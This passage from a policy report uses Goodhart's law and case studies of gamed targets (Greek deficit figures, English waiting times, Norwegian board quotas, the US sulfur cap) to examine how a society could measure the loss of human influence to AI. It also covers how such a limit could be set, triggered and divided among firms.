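A proxy can also fail when conditions move outside the range in which people observed its correlation with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this failure as harder to anticipate than noise because behavior changes sharply. The nearest case is British monetary policy, the subject on which the economist Charles Goodhart had stated his law in 1975. In 1980 the government tried to control inflation by setting a target of 7% to 11% for growth in a broad measure of the money supply. Money grew much faster than the target, yet inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to below 5% in 1983. The case fits only loosely because the government had also just lifted controls on banks and foreign exchange, which changed how much money people held and why.

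The third failure comes from changing something that accompanies the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, raising every student's grade doesn't teach them anything more. Norway's quota may be a milder example, since it put women on boards but did little for other women in the same companies.

Finally, people with their own goals may manipulate the proxy, as Greek officials did with the budget deficit. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this category is too broad to be much use. The objection is fair, because a manipulator can exploit any of the other three weaknesses, but the distinction still matters when choosing a remedy. A larger sample, which reduces noise, doesn't stop someone from falsifying the data.

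El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of pushing a proxy further depends on how often it departs very far from the goal. In some cases, pushing further is useless, but where huge discrepancies are fairly common, it can harm the goal. A well-maintained smokestack monitor is rarely wrong by much, whereas the imaginary bank could raise its human decision share from 1% to 100% by renaming its fraud checks.

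### Budget deficits in the European Union

EU governments agreed in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 to keep their annual deficits within 3% of GDP, and countries that wanted to adopt the euro had to meet the limit first. Some used legal means to lower the deficits they reported. In 1997, the year used to judge which countries could join at the start, France Télécom paid the French government 37.5 billion francs, about 0.5% of GDP, to take over the company's future pension costs. The payment reduced that year's deficit, but the pension costs did not count until later. France reported a deficit of 3.0%.

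Greece went much further. In March 2004 it reported deficits of between 1.4% and 2.0% of GDP for each of the years from 2000 to 2003, according to the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010). Six months later, after a new government had ordered an audit, the revised figures ranged from 3.7% to 4.6%, which moved all four years from below the limit to above it, and further revisions followed.

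| Year | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1.7% | 5.6% (October 2007) |
| 2007 | 2.8% | 3.7% (October 2009) |
| 2008 | 5.0% | 7.7% (October 2009) |
| 2009 | 3.7% (planned) | 15.4% (November 2010) |

The last figure comes from a report by the news agency MNI. The financial crisis and election-year spending explain part of the gap in that year, but the years in the other rows had already ended when Greece first reported their figures.

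Many of the corrections concerned what to count. Unrecorded military spending accounted for nearly all of the revision for 2000. The European Commission also found that Greece had counted transfers from the state budget as income for DEKA, a public body, without counting them as spending by the state. Recording only the receiving side of such a transfer lowers the reported deficit by the full amount. Revisions to GDP changed the ratios too. When Greece revised its GDP upward in 2007, its debt for 2003 fell from 107.8% of GDP to 97.9%, although the amount it owed had not fallen.

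Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, made ten visits to check Greek figures between 2004 and 2009 and published five formal reservations about them. But it had no power to audit the underlying accounts, and the rules relied on governments cooperating in good faith. Greece's statistical office was not independent of the finance ministry, and officials sometimes passed on figures by telephone with no written record. The European Commission concluded that even if Greece had made every technical improvement Eurostat asked for, it could still have deliberately misreported its 2009 figures.

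The EU gave Eurostat stronger powers to inspect accounts in 2010 and later introduced fines for manipulated statistics. In 2015 it fined Spain €18.93 million because the region of Valencia had concealed health spending. A limit on lost human influence would need such powers from the start, especially if it bound governments as well as companies.

### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the British government gave each health service organization in England an annual rating of up to three stars, based largely on a few key targets. Managers of badly rated organizations faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet planning.

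Official results improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but three years later even the worst reached nearly 70%.

Investigators found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses recorded at each minute should fall gradually as response times get longer, but at these services it spiked at eight minutes and then dropped. Services also differed in what they counted as life-threatening, giving that label to anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls.

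Hospitals that had to see emergency patients within four hours could delay the start of the measured wait by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. Those ambulances were then unavailable for other emergencies. Some hospitals met a target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in a hallway and calling them beds. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

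No agency systematically audited the figures. In spot checks at 41 hospital organizations, auditors found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. The official share of emergency patients seen within the four-hour target was 96% for 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in independent surveys said they had been seen within that time.

Bevan and Hood argue that managers who report accurately may start gaming the targets too, once they see that others' misreporting puts them at a disadvantage. Senior officials may also prefer not to check the figures. In the Soviet Union, the ministries that supervised factories depended on the same output figures, so they tolerated or even encouraged false reports. A government that had promised to protect human influence would have a similar reason to accept flattering figures from companies.

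### Women on Norwegian boards

A Norwegian law passed in 2003 required the boards of public limited companies to be at least 40% women and at least 40% men. Existing companies had until January 2008 to comply, and a court could dissolve any that refused. Officials could check compliance easily because companies must register their directors. Women's share of board seats at these companies rose from about 6% in 2002 to about 40% in 2008.

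Companies could escape the quota without falsifying anything, because the law covered public limited companies but not private ones, and a company could change from one form to the other. Bøhren and Staubo (2014), in *Does mandatory gender balance work?*, found that about half the companies changed to a form the quota did not cover. Some had other reasons, but conversion was more common among companies with few women directors.

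Departures like these can raise an average without changing anyone's behavior. Suppose women hold 10% of the seats at fifty companies and 30% at fifty others of the same size. If the first fifty leave the category, the average rises from 20% to 30% without any new appointments. If a minimum human decision share applied only to listed companies, or only to large ones, the measured share could rise in the same way.

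Among companies that stayed, the quota achieved its immediate aim. Bertrand, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?*, found that the women who joined boards after the reform were better qualified than their female predecessors, and that the pay gap between male and female directors narrowed. But they found no clear benefit to other women at these companies. Whether the quota succeeded therefore depends on whether the goal was fairer boardrooms or wider equality. Reserving board seats for humans would raise the same question. In December 2023 Norway's parliament extended the quota to larger private companies, which it had left out two decades earlier.

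### Sulfur dioxide in the United States

Coal-fired power plants emit sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In the 1970s the United States set limits on its concentration in local air. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that power companies responded by building more than 400 tall smokestacks, many over 500 feet high. The air near the plants became cleaner, but the gas traveled farther and came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away. The standard relied on a physical measurement that was hard to fake, but it measured the gas in local air rather than the total amount emitted.

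A 1990 law instead capped plants' total emissions. From 2000 the cap covered nearly all fossil-fueled plants in the continental United States and was 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. Each plant needed a permit for every ton it emitted and paid a $2,000 fine for each ton without one, but it could buy permits from other plants. Nearly all plants complied. Between 1990 and 2004 their emissions fell from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, even though they generated 25% more electricity from coal. By 2010 emissions were down to 5.1 million tons.

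Instruments in the smokestacks take continuous readings. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Progress Report* (2024) states that such instruments measured 99% of the sulfur dioxide from plants in a related program in 2023. The plants run the instruments but must test them regularly, and EPA audits the data. A gap in the record does not help the plant. Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, describes a Texas plant whose recorded emissions nearly quadrupled in 2025. Its owner blamed a broken monitor and said EPA's rules for filling in missing data had produced a figure above the true one. Under a similar rule for AI, any decision without a proper record would count as automated.

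The fall in emissions also shows up in measurements that the power companies do not make. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results* reports that the sulfate reaching the ground in rain and snow fell by more than 70% between 1989–1991 and 2020–2022. The number of monitored lakes and streams receiving harmful amounts of acid also fell sharply.

Similar instruments worked less well in China. After tighter limits took effect in July 2014, smokestack monitors recorded a 13.9% fall in sulfur dioxide concentrations. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these readings with satellite data, which showed a fall about half as large. Satellites also detect sulfur from other sources, so the difference alone does not prove cheating. But the two records agreed least in the regions with the toughest new limits, where plants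 had the most reason to cheat.

The US cap was only one reason the air became cleaner. Cheaper rail transport had already made low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana more attractive, and later regulations and a shift away from coal reduced emissions further. The cap also no longer restrains any plants. EPA's *Progress Report* (2021) shows that plants emitted 778,120 tons in 2020, when they had about 66 million permits available. Emissions from coal plants could therefore rise by 18% in 2025 and stay far below the cap.

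Even the planners' reason for capping sulfur dioxide turned out to be incomplete. Schmalensee and Stavins report that lakes and forests recovered more slowly than expected, and that over 95% of the estimated benefits came from fewer deaths and illnesses caused by fine particles. Those benefits were worth at least $50 billion a year, compared with costs of at most $2 billion. Cutting sulfur dioxide still helped because the gas itself caused the damage. Raising the human decision share is not sure to help in the same way, because a signature does no good unless the person signing has some influence.

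### What made a target hard to game

Four features separate the sulfur cap from the deficit limit:

- **A fixed unit.** A ton of sulfur dioxide is the same at every plant. A deficit depends on accounting rules.
- **Independent figures.** The people who have to meet the target cannot quietly change the result.
- **A close link to the harm.** Improving the figure directly reduces the thing people are worried about.
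- **Few ways to relabel.** Nobody can meet the target by renaming an activity or moving it outside the rule.

The table scores each target and each of the three indicators of human influence 0, 1 or 2 on each feature. It also scores two of the tests described earlier, planted errors and the drills in which staff redirect assets without AI.

| | Fixed unit | Independent figures | Close to the harm | Hard to relabel | Total |
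|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur cap | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Board quota | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| English waiting times | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Deficit limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Human decision share | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Labor share | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Human ownership of capital | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Planted errors | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Drills without AI | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

These scores are judgments, and four cases chosen with hindsight cannot prove that the features matter equally. The board quota scores 0 for its link to the harm on the assumption that its aim was equality throughout the company. It would score 2 if the aim was only to have more women directors.

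The human decision share scores worst because companies both define the decisions and keep the records. The labor share earns only 1 point for independence because, although official statisticians calculate it, a national floor would bind the government that employs them, as in Greece. Ownership is easy to look up in a register but is a weak indicator of who is in control.

Planted errors and drills do better because an outsider observes what people can do instead of relying on an institution's own records. The result is closer to a smokestack reading than to a budget. They still fall short of the sulfur cap, since one planted error may be much harder to spot than another, and a drill covers only the functions the inspector chooses.

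Inspectors could make gaming harder still by keeping some details secret. Bevan and Hood suggest copying speed cameras. Drivers may know where a camera is, but not whether it is switched on or exactly what speed triggers it. They illustrate the danger of a public threshold with the case of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Statisticians later applied a monitoring method to old records and found that it would have identified Shipman in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think a doctor who knew the threshold would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. An indicator of human influence that works well on past data could fail for the same reason once companies know a penalty depends on it.

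### Whether a gamed target is better than none

England's waiting times are the best evidence that a flawed target can still help. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are a useful comparison because they had similar health services but no star ratings. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. English hospitals would have had to hide about one in ten waiting patients to create even the gap with Scotland. That is unlikely, since the auditors found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 organizations.

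Penalties seem to have improved ambulance response times, because the eight-minute target had existed since 1996 but performance jumped only once star ratings depended on it. In the patient surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department also rose, from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% two years later. The health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by the LSE, had "no doubt" that the approach reduced waits. Bevan and Hood are more cautious, because nobody knows how much care got worse where there was no target.

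A limit on lost human influence might also do some good even if some companies gamed it. If a law required a thousand companies to restore human review and a third of them faked it, the other two-thirds would still have people checking decisions. The law would be worth having if those checks caught enough mistakes to justify their cost.

Hospital patients know roughly how long they waited, so a survey could expose false waiting times, but people whose loan applications never reached a human usually cannot tell. False figures on human influence could therefore last much longer and discourage people from objecting while they still had the skills to take over from AI. To guard against this, a statistical office could test a random sample of institutions itself, attach no penalty to the results, and treat a growing gap between them and the official figure as a sign of gaming.

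## Setting the threshold and what happens when it is crossed

Even if companies cannot easily game an indicator, a government has to decide how much loss of human influence to allow and what to do if the loss is greater. It could set a floor, which the indicator may not fall below, or a trigger, a level that starts a fixed response such as an inquiry. It could also set a ratchet, which limits how fast the indicator may fall. Few proposals for measuring human influence include any of these, but one about culture does.

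### An index with a legal trigger

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index for what people in a country read, watch, listen to and talk about. It argues that culture needs such a safeguard more than the economy does, because people notice when they lose their jobs but may not notice when AI changes what they want. If they didn't notice, they wouldn't protest or vote against it, so a rule triggered by complaints would take effect too late.

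The index has four parts, each scored from 0 to 1. The last column gives an example of what would produce a score of 0.80.

| Part | What it measures | A score of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Share of people's attention that goes to works humans made | AI-made content takes up 20% of viewing, reading and listening time |
| Selection | Share of decisions about what to show people that humans meaningfully oversee, weighted by audience | Humans oversee every such decision on channels with 80% of the audience, and none elsewhere |
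| Participation | Share of social time that people spend with each other and not with AI | Four hours with people for every hour with AI |
| Diversity | Variety of AI-made culture, compared with human-made culture | 2.4 bits of variety, compared with 3 |

Sahoo measures variety by Shannon entropy, which is 3 bits for eight equally common styles and 2 bits for four. The diversity score cannot exceed 1, even if AI-made culture is more varied than human-made culture. The index is a weighted average of the parts:

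index = w₁ · production + w₂ · selection + w₃ · participation + w₄ · diversity

The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1. With equal weights, the country in the table scores 0.80, or 80 on a scale of 100.

Companies whose AI systems reach a large enough audience would have to report every quarter how those systems affect each part. If any part fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months, regulators would have to open a review, in which the companies would bear the burden of proof. Sahoo calls this an adaptive ratchet. It limits the speed of a fall only indirectly, because crossing the threshold starts a review but forbids nothing by itself. Diversity is the only part with a floor.

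Sahoo would leave citizens' assemblies to decide how many points should start a review, as well as the weights and the diversity floor. A lottery would select their members, with guaranteed places for minorities and other cultural communities. The proposal comes from a workshop paper that does not calculate the index for any country and leaves empirical tests for later.

The component scores need work before anyone could attach penalties to them. If a lonely person with four hours of company a day starts talking to an AI for an extra hour, the participation score falls from 1 to 0.80, even though the person sees friends just as often. The diversity score can rise when human culture becomes less varied. Suppose AI-made music has four equally common styles and human-made music has eight, which gives a score of 2/3. If human musicians then abandon half their styles, the score rises to 1 because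 the standard of comparison has dropped. Sahoo recognizes this and says the assemblies would have to adjust the floor. The selection score counts oversight as meaningful only if humans override the software often enough, which can reward people for reversing good decisions.

### One figure or several

A single figure that averages several measures is easy to publish and write into law. It also lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another. For example, a country might accept more AI-made music if people were spending more time together.

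But an average can hide a collapse in one part, just as it would hide a loss of recoverability. A country that scores 0.80 on all four parts has the same average as one that scores 0.95 on three parts and 0.35 on participation, where people spend almost two-thirds of their social time with AI.

| | All four at 0.80 | Three at 0.95, one at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.74 |
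| Lowest part | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Breaks a floor of 0.60 for the average? | No | No |
| Breaks a floor of 0.60 for each part? | No | Yes |

The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which penalizes uneven results. The United Nations has used a geometric mean in its Human Development Index since 2010, partly for this reason. Here it lowers the second country's score by only 0.06, so a floor would have to be set very close to the normal level to detect the problem.

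The choice of weights can also hide low participation. If the second country's assembly gave participation a weight of 0.10 and the other parts 0.30 each, the index would be 0.89. Another country with identical habits but equal weights would score 0.80. Sahoo wants each jurisdiction to set its own weights so that experts do not impose one culture's priorities on everyone. But different weights make comparisons between countries unreliable. They would also complicate Sahoo's proposed global index, which an international body could use to recommend temporary bans on some kinds of AI.

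Separate floors solve the averaging problem but create more chances for a false alarm. If each of four floors has a 5% chance a year of producing a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With ten floors it is about 40%. A legislature should therefore reserve separate floors for the few losses that nothing else could make up for, and publish the other measures for information only. Sahoo's ratchet tracks each part separately, so within a single country the average would not trigger anything.

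### A level or a rate of change

A limit on how fast human influence may fall can be set without knowing which level is dangerous. A sudden fall is worrying at any level because institutions and voters have little time to adjust, and this limit can trigger a review while most human influence remains.

A threshold based on the rate of decline can also miss a large loss. Suppose a fall of more than 5 points in 12 months starts a review. A part of the index could then fall by 4.9 points every year, from 80 to 31 in ten years, without starting one. Companies that knew the limit could spread out their product launches to stay just below it, much as English ambulance services recorded a suspicious number of responses at just under eight minutes. Once a part is at 5 or below, it can fall to zero without starting a review.

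This affects one of Sahoo's formal claims, that cultural harm could not spread undetected to the economy and politics for longer than the ratchet's 12-month period. Sahoo assumes accurate measurement and working enforcement, but even with both, the ten-year fall from 80 to 31 would never start a review.

A floor catches slow declines but may miss a rapid one that starts from a high level. A third option is to limit the total fall from the highest level on record. The table compares the three rules on a slow decline, a sudden drop and a year of bad data.

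| Rule | Falls 4.9 points a year from 80 | Drops from 95 to 83 in a year and stays there | Bad data show 74 for a year when the true figure is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fall of more than 5 points in 12 months | Never | Year 1 | Year 1 (false alarm) |
| A floor of 60 | Year 5 | Never | Never |
| More than 10 points below the highest level on record | Year 3 | Year 1 | Never |

The third rule does best in these examples, but it has two drawbacks. A single reading that is too high raises the standard for every later year. The rule also gives people no way to choose to have AI do more. Sahoo acknowledges that a community may legitimately choose a path that lowers its score, and calls this a tension without a clean resolution. A legislature could let the public reset the record by vote, if it limited how often anyone could call such a vote.

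### An automatic response or a review

An automatic response is fast and gives companies no chance to lobby over each case. A review is slower, but reviewers can find that the data are wrong, or that the figure fell because people delegated work they never wanted to do.

The EU's deficit limit shows how a review can fail when the people judging a breach know that their own countries might be next. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and other governments' finance ministers were due to increase the pressure on them but put the procedures on hold instead. In 2016 the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, then set both fines at zero.

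Automatic rules can fail too. In 1985 the US Congress set annual deficit targets and required automatic spending cuts if the government missed them. Congress relaxed the targets in 1987 and abandoned the system in 1990, when it would have required very large cuts. An automatic response that is too painful to carry out may be no stronger than a review.

A more durable design would combine a small automatic response with a deadline. When the measure crossed the threshold, companies might have to wait 90 days before handing new kinds of decisions to AI, while existing systems kept running. Reviewers could end the pause early or extend it, and they would have to publish their reasons.

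The burden of proof determines who benefits from delay. If regulators must prove harm, a company can keep operating while it contests every document. Sahoo proposes that the company instead show that its system is acceptable, which gives it a reason to hand over its data quickly. This is fair only if the company can tell how much of the fall in human influence it caused, which is difficult when thousands of firms contributed.

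### Why nobody knows where the line should be

Doctors can say which blood pressures are dangerous because they have followed many thousands of patients with high and low readings. People have not yet lost their influence to AI in any country, so there are no cases to show where the threshold lies. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points as an open research question.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies with the best data, publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which some participants doubted that anyone could define a useful red line for automated AI research. One worried that making a line more concrete would make it less relevant to the real danger.

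Thresholds from mathematical models are hard to apply to a real society. Park and colleagues calibrated their model of skill loss to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and found a critical threshold of about 0.85 on the model's scale. A regulator could not convert that into a minimum share of decisions made by humans without knowing how the model's scale corresponds to that share, which nobody has measured.

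The threshold may also differ between institutions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human participation in high-stakes domains, such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Each minimum would depend on how much legitimacy the domain needs and how easily people could reverse a loss of control. They define the minimum in terms of human presence in decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision by agreeing, but they give no numbers.

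For bodies that vote, the voting rule determines the threshold, as it did on the five-member board. In an assembly of 100 where a decision needs 51 votes, AIs with 50 seats cannot win alone. If decisions must be unanimous, a single human can block any of them but cannot pass one without the AIs. These thresholds are better founded than a guessed percentage because crossing them changes who can win. They do not cover agenda control or institutions that rarely vote.

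Other domains need different kinds of minimum. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which amounts to a minimum of 100% for that decision. The same minimum would not work in an electricity grid, where equipment has to correct some imbalances within seconds. Requiring that people set the grid's priorities, such as which districts lose power first, and can change them would make more sense.

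Where no natural threshold exists, a legislature could set a provisional floor a fixed distance below the current level. If the figure is 80 today, the floor might be 70. Its main purpose would be to force a public decision before the figure fell below 70, since the legislature would have to vote to lower the floor. It would not need to mark the point where danger begins. This safeguard weakens if such votes become routine. For example, the US Congress has raised, extended or revised its limit on government debt more than 70 times since 1960.

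### How delay moves the line

A society can cross the threshold before the figure that shows it is published. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a yearly figure describes conditions 12 months before its publication, that length would double about 3.3 times (12/3.6) during the delay, so AI systems would handle tasks about ten times longer by the time the figure appears. With a three-month delay, the tasks would be less than twice as long.

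Human influence would not shrink tenfold in that year, because organizations adopt AI more slowly than it improves. But the old figure could be a poor guide to which jobs people still do, and a remedy suited to last year's systems might not work for the new ones.

Collecting the data is only the first delay. Officials then have to review the result and enforce a response, and companies may go to court. A trigger therefore has to be well above the level that worries people:

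trigger = danger level + (fastest likely fall per year × total delay in years) + margin for error

Suppose officials suspect that trouble starts at 50 and think the figure could fall by 10 points a year. If the data are a year old and the response takes six months, the figure could be 15 points below the latest reading by the time the response takes effect. Adding those 15 points and 4 for measurement error to 50, the officials should set the trigger at 69. Cutting the total delay to six months would lower it to 59. Companies that dislike a tight limit would therefore have a good reason to support faster statistics, since the lower trigger would leave 10 more points of room for using AI.

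Sahoo's quarterly reports would help with the first delay, but the citizens' assemblies meet in cycles of 18 months. At METR's rate, task length would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Sahoo recognizes the mismatch and proposes requiring approval before new classes of cultural AI are released. This would keep the assemblies from always lagging behind, but harmless products could wait more than a year for approval. It would also do little about existing products whose use keeps growing.

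Early figures are less accurate, as the short-lived record low in the US labor share showed. A fast, rough figure is enough to start an inquiry, but a response that shuts down a service should wait for better data.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Suppose the floor is 60 and the error in each reading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. A reading below 60 is a false alarm if the true figure is 62, and a reading of 60 or more is a missed breach if the true figure is 58. The table shows how often each mistake would happen in a year, assuming that errors in quarterly readings are as large as those in yearly readings and independent of each other.

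| What counts as a breach | Chance of a false alarm when the true figure is 62 | Chance of no alarm all year when the true figure is 58 |
|---|---|---|
| One yearly reading below 60 | 16% | 16% |
| Any quarterly reading below 60 | 50% | Less than 0.1% |
| Two quarterly readings in a row below 60 | 7% | 7% |

Requiring two low quarterly readings in a row reduces both mistakes compared with a single yearly reading, although no alarm can come before the second quarter. It does not help if every reading has the same error. For example, if banks have relabeled their fraud checks as "alerts", the figure will be wrong by a similar amount every quarter, and more readings will only make officials more confident in it.

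If a missed breach does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth acting whenever the chance of a real breach is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The gradual disempowerment argument implies a threshold below 10%, because a permanent loss of influence would do far more harm than a few months without some useful software. On this reasoning, a government should accept many false alarms.

But each false alarm gives companies an example of a harmless product that the law stopped, and after several, a legislature may repeal the law or officials may start ignoring the figure. Responses should therefore impose little burden when the evidence is weak and more as it becomes stronger. With the numbers above, one reading below 69 might require an independent sample check. Two in a row might trigger a pause on new delegations in the affected sector. Only a confirmed breach of the floor would require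 institutions to return decisions to people.

### Payments that start automatically

Governments already use labor statistics to start payments without a new vote. In the United States, the Extended Benefits program gives unemployed people extra weeks of support when their state's unemployment becomes severe. Its standard rule uses both the level and the rate of change of the share of insured workers who are claiming benefits. The share must average at least 5% over 13 weeks, and it must be at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years.

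Requiring both high unemployment and a recent rise caused trouble after the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer much higher than in the previous two years, so states risked losing the extra weeks of benefits while jobs were still scarce. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead. A trigger for lost human influence could fail in the same way if it required both a low level and a recent fall, because influence could stay low long after it stopped falling. It would be safer to let either condition start the response.

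In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households early in a recession. The payments would start when the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. The average crossed that threshold in 2024, but no recession followed that year. If Congress had adopted the proposal, the false alarm would have cost public money, but households would have received it and no business would have had to stop operating.

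The same approach could soften the effects of automation. A payment could start when employment fell sharply in the occupations most exposed to AI, and stop when it recovered. Monthly unemployment figures would work better here than the labor share, because they appear within weeks and statisticians revise them much less. But payments would not return any decisions to people, and they would make households more dependent on the government, so they could supplement a limit on lost influence but not replace it.

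### What current laws and proposals require

As of early December 2026, none of the main laws and proposals sets a measured standard for how much influence people must keep across a society, though a few come close in narrower ways.

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the law does not specify well how much they must understand. The one relevant number it contains is for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from their face or other physical features, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This is a participation threshold of the kind Moon and Boudreaux recommend, but it applies to a single decision and does not limit the total.

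On November 30, 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". The first of its four guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks, and public benefit. All four are principles rather than measurements, but measurements could follow, since the government's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. A binding British limit is further off because the government puts international agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

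OpenAI has proposed thresholds for AI capability rather than human influence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that AI should maximize human empowerment and that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposed measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options.

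Perplexity would be harder to relabel than a human decision share, since anyone with access to the model and the same text could repeat the test. But it measures the AI, not people's influence. If every employer in a country adopted the same hiring software, human influence over hiring could collapse without any change in the software's perplexity. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to human control. According to Constantin, OpenAI has not said where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

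*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on advanced AI that are before the US Congress or in preparation. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes nearest to a measured standard of human control. It would let a federal AI center require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

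The draft lets the center choose those levels of oversight. The center could require a minimum catch rate on planted errors, or accept a written promise that a person is in charge. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a sponsor's statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says the legislation would impose civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stronger protections. A state could therefore add a numerical minimum if the federal center did not.

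Hashim and colleagues consider delay the draft's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. That is five doublings, as long as one cycle of Sahoo's assemblies. The oversight requirement would apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models, but it would not limit how many decisions banks, hospitals and ministries hand over to those models once they are on sale.

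## Dividing a society-wide limit among firms and AI systems

A government that has chosen a floor and a response still has to decide which firms must change what they do. This is difficult because no single firm breaks an aggregate limit. Suppose people make 80% of a country's consequential decisions, the law sets a floor of 75%, and it exempts any firm that lowers the national figure by less than 0.01 percentage points. In one year, 10,000 firms each automate enough decisions to lower the figure by 0.001 points. Together they push it down to 70%, although each firm has complied with the law and used only a tenth of its exemption.

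Even an exemption this small would add up to 100 points across 10,000 firms, which is more than the measure could fall. To stop the fall at 75%, the government would have to allow each firm only 0.0005 points. Any firm it prosecuted could also truthfully reply that the fall would have been 9.999 points without its contribution, so the country would have crossed the floor anyway. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite earlier work that treats such harms as a separate category, in which no single actor bears primary responsibility.

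The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. The court let her seek damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A government could likewise divide lost influence in proportion to something it can observe, such as AI sales. It could also measure the loss by vendor. If four vendors of equal size supplied all 10,000 firms, each would account for 2.5 points, or 250 times the exemption. But a vendor may not know whether its customers use the software to replace a decision-maker or to help one.

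### Why firms do not hold back voluntarily

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model an industry in which every firm automates even though each can see that automation will hurt them all. For example, if a task costs 100 when a worker does it and 30 when AI does it, automating it saves 70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that automated bears only 3.5 of that loss.

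Each further task is harder to automate, so firms stop at some point, but with these numbers they automate 1.9 times as many tasks as would maximize their joint profits. An agreement among five of the ten firms would remove only about half of the excess automation in those five, and each member would gain by quitting. A tax of 31.5 per automated task, equal to the loss each task imposes on rivals, would remove the entire excess.

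The harm in this model is lost sales, and it disappears if displaced workers find equally well-paid jobs. The loss of influence might remain even then, since people can earn good wages without deciding anything. But the incentive to automate is the same, because a firm keeps all the savings from automating a decision while other people bear nearly all of the lost influence.

### Quotas, floors and permits

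The table compares five ways to divide a limit.

| Method | Who measures | Who pays | Effect on useful automation | Likely escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | A national regulator | Firms with the most to gain from AI | Blocks valuable and trivial uses alike | Keep people on the least important decisions |
| Floors by sector | Each sector's regulator | Firms in that sector and their customers | Blocks some uses, in chosen sectors only | Move the work to a sector with a lower floor |
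| Tradable permits | A permit registry and inspectors | Firms that automate | Keeps the most profitable uses | Automate without a permit |
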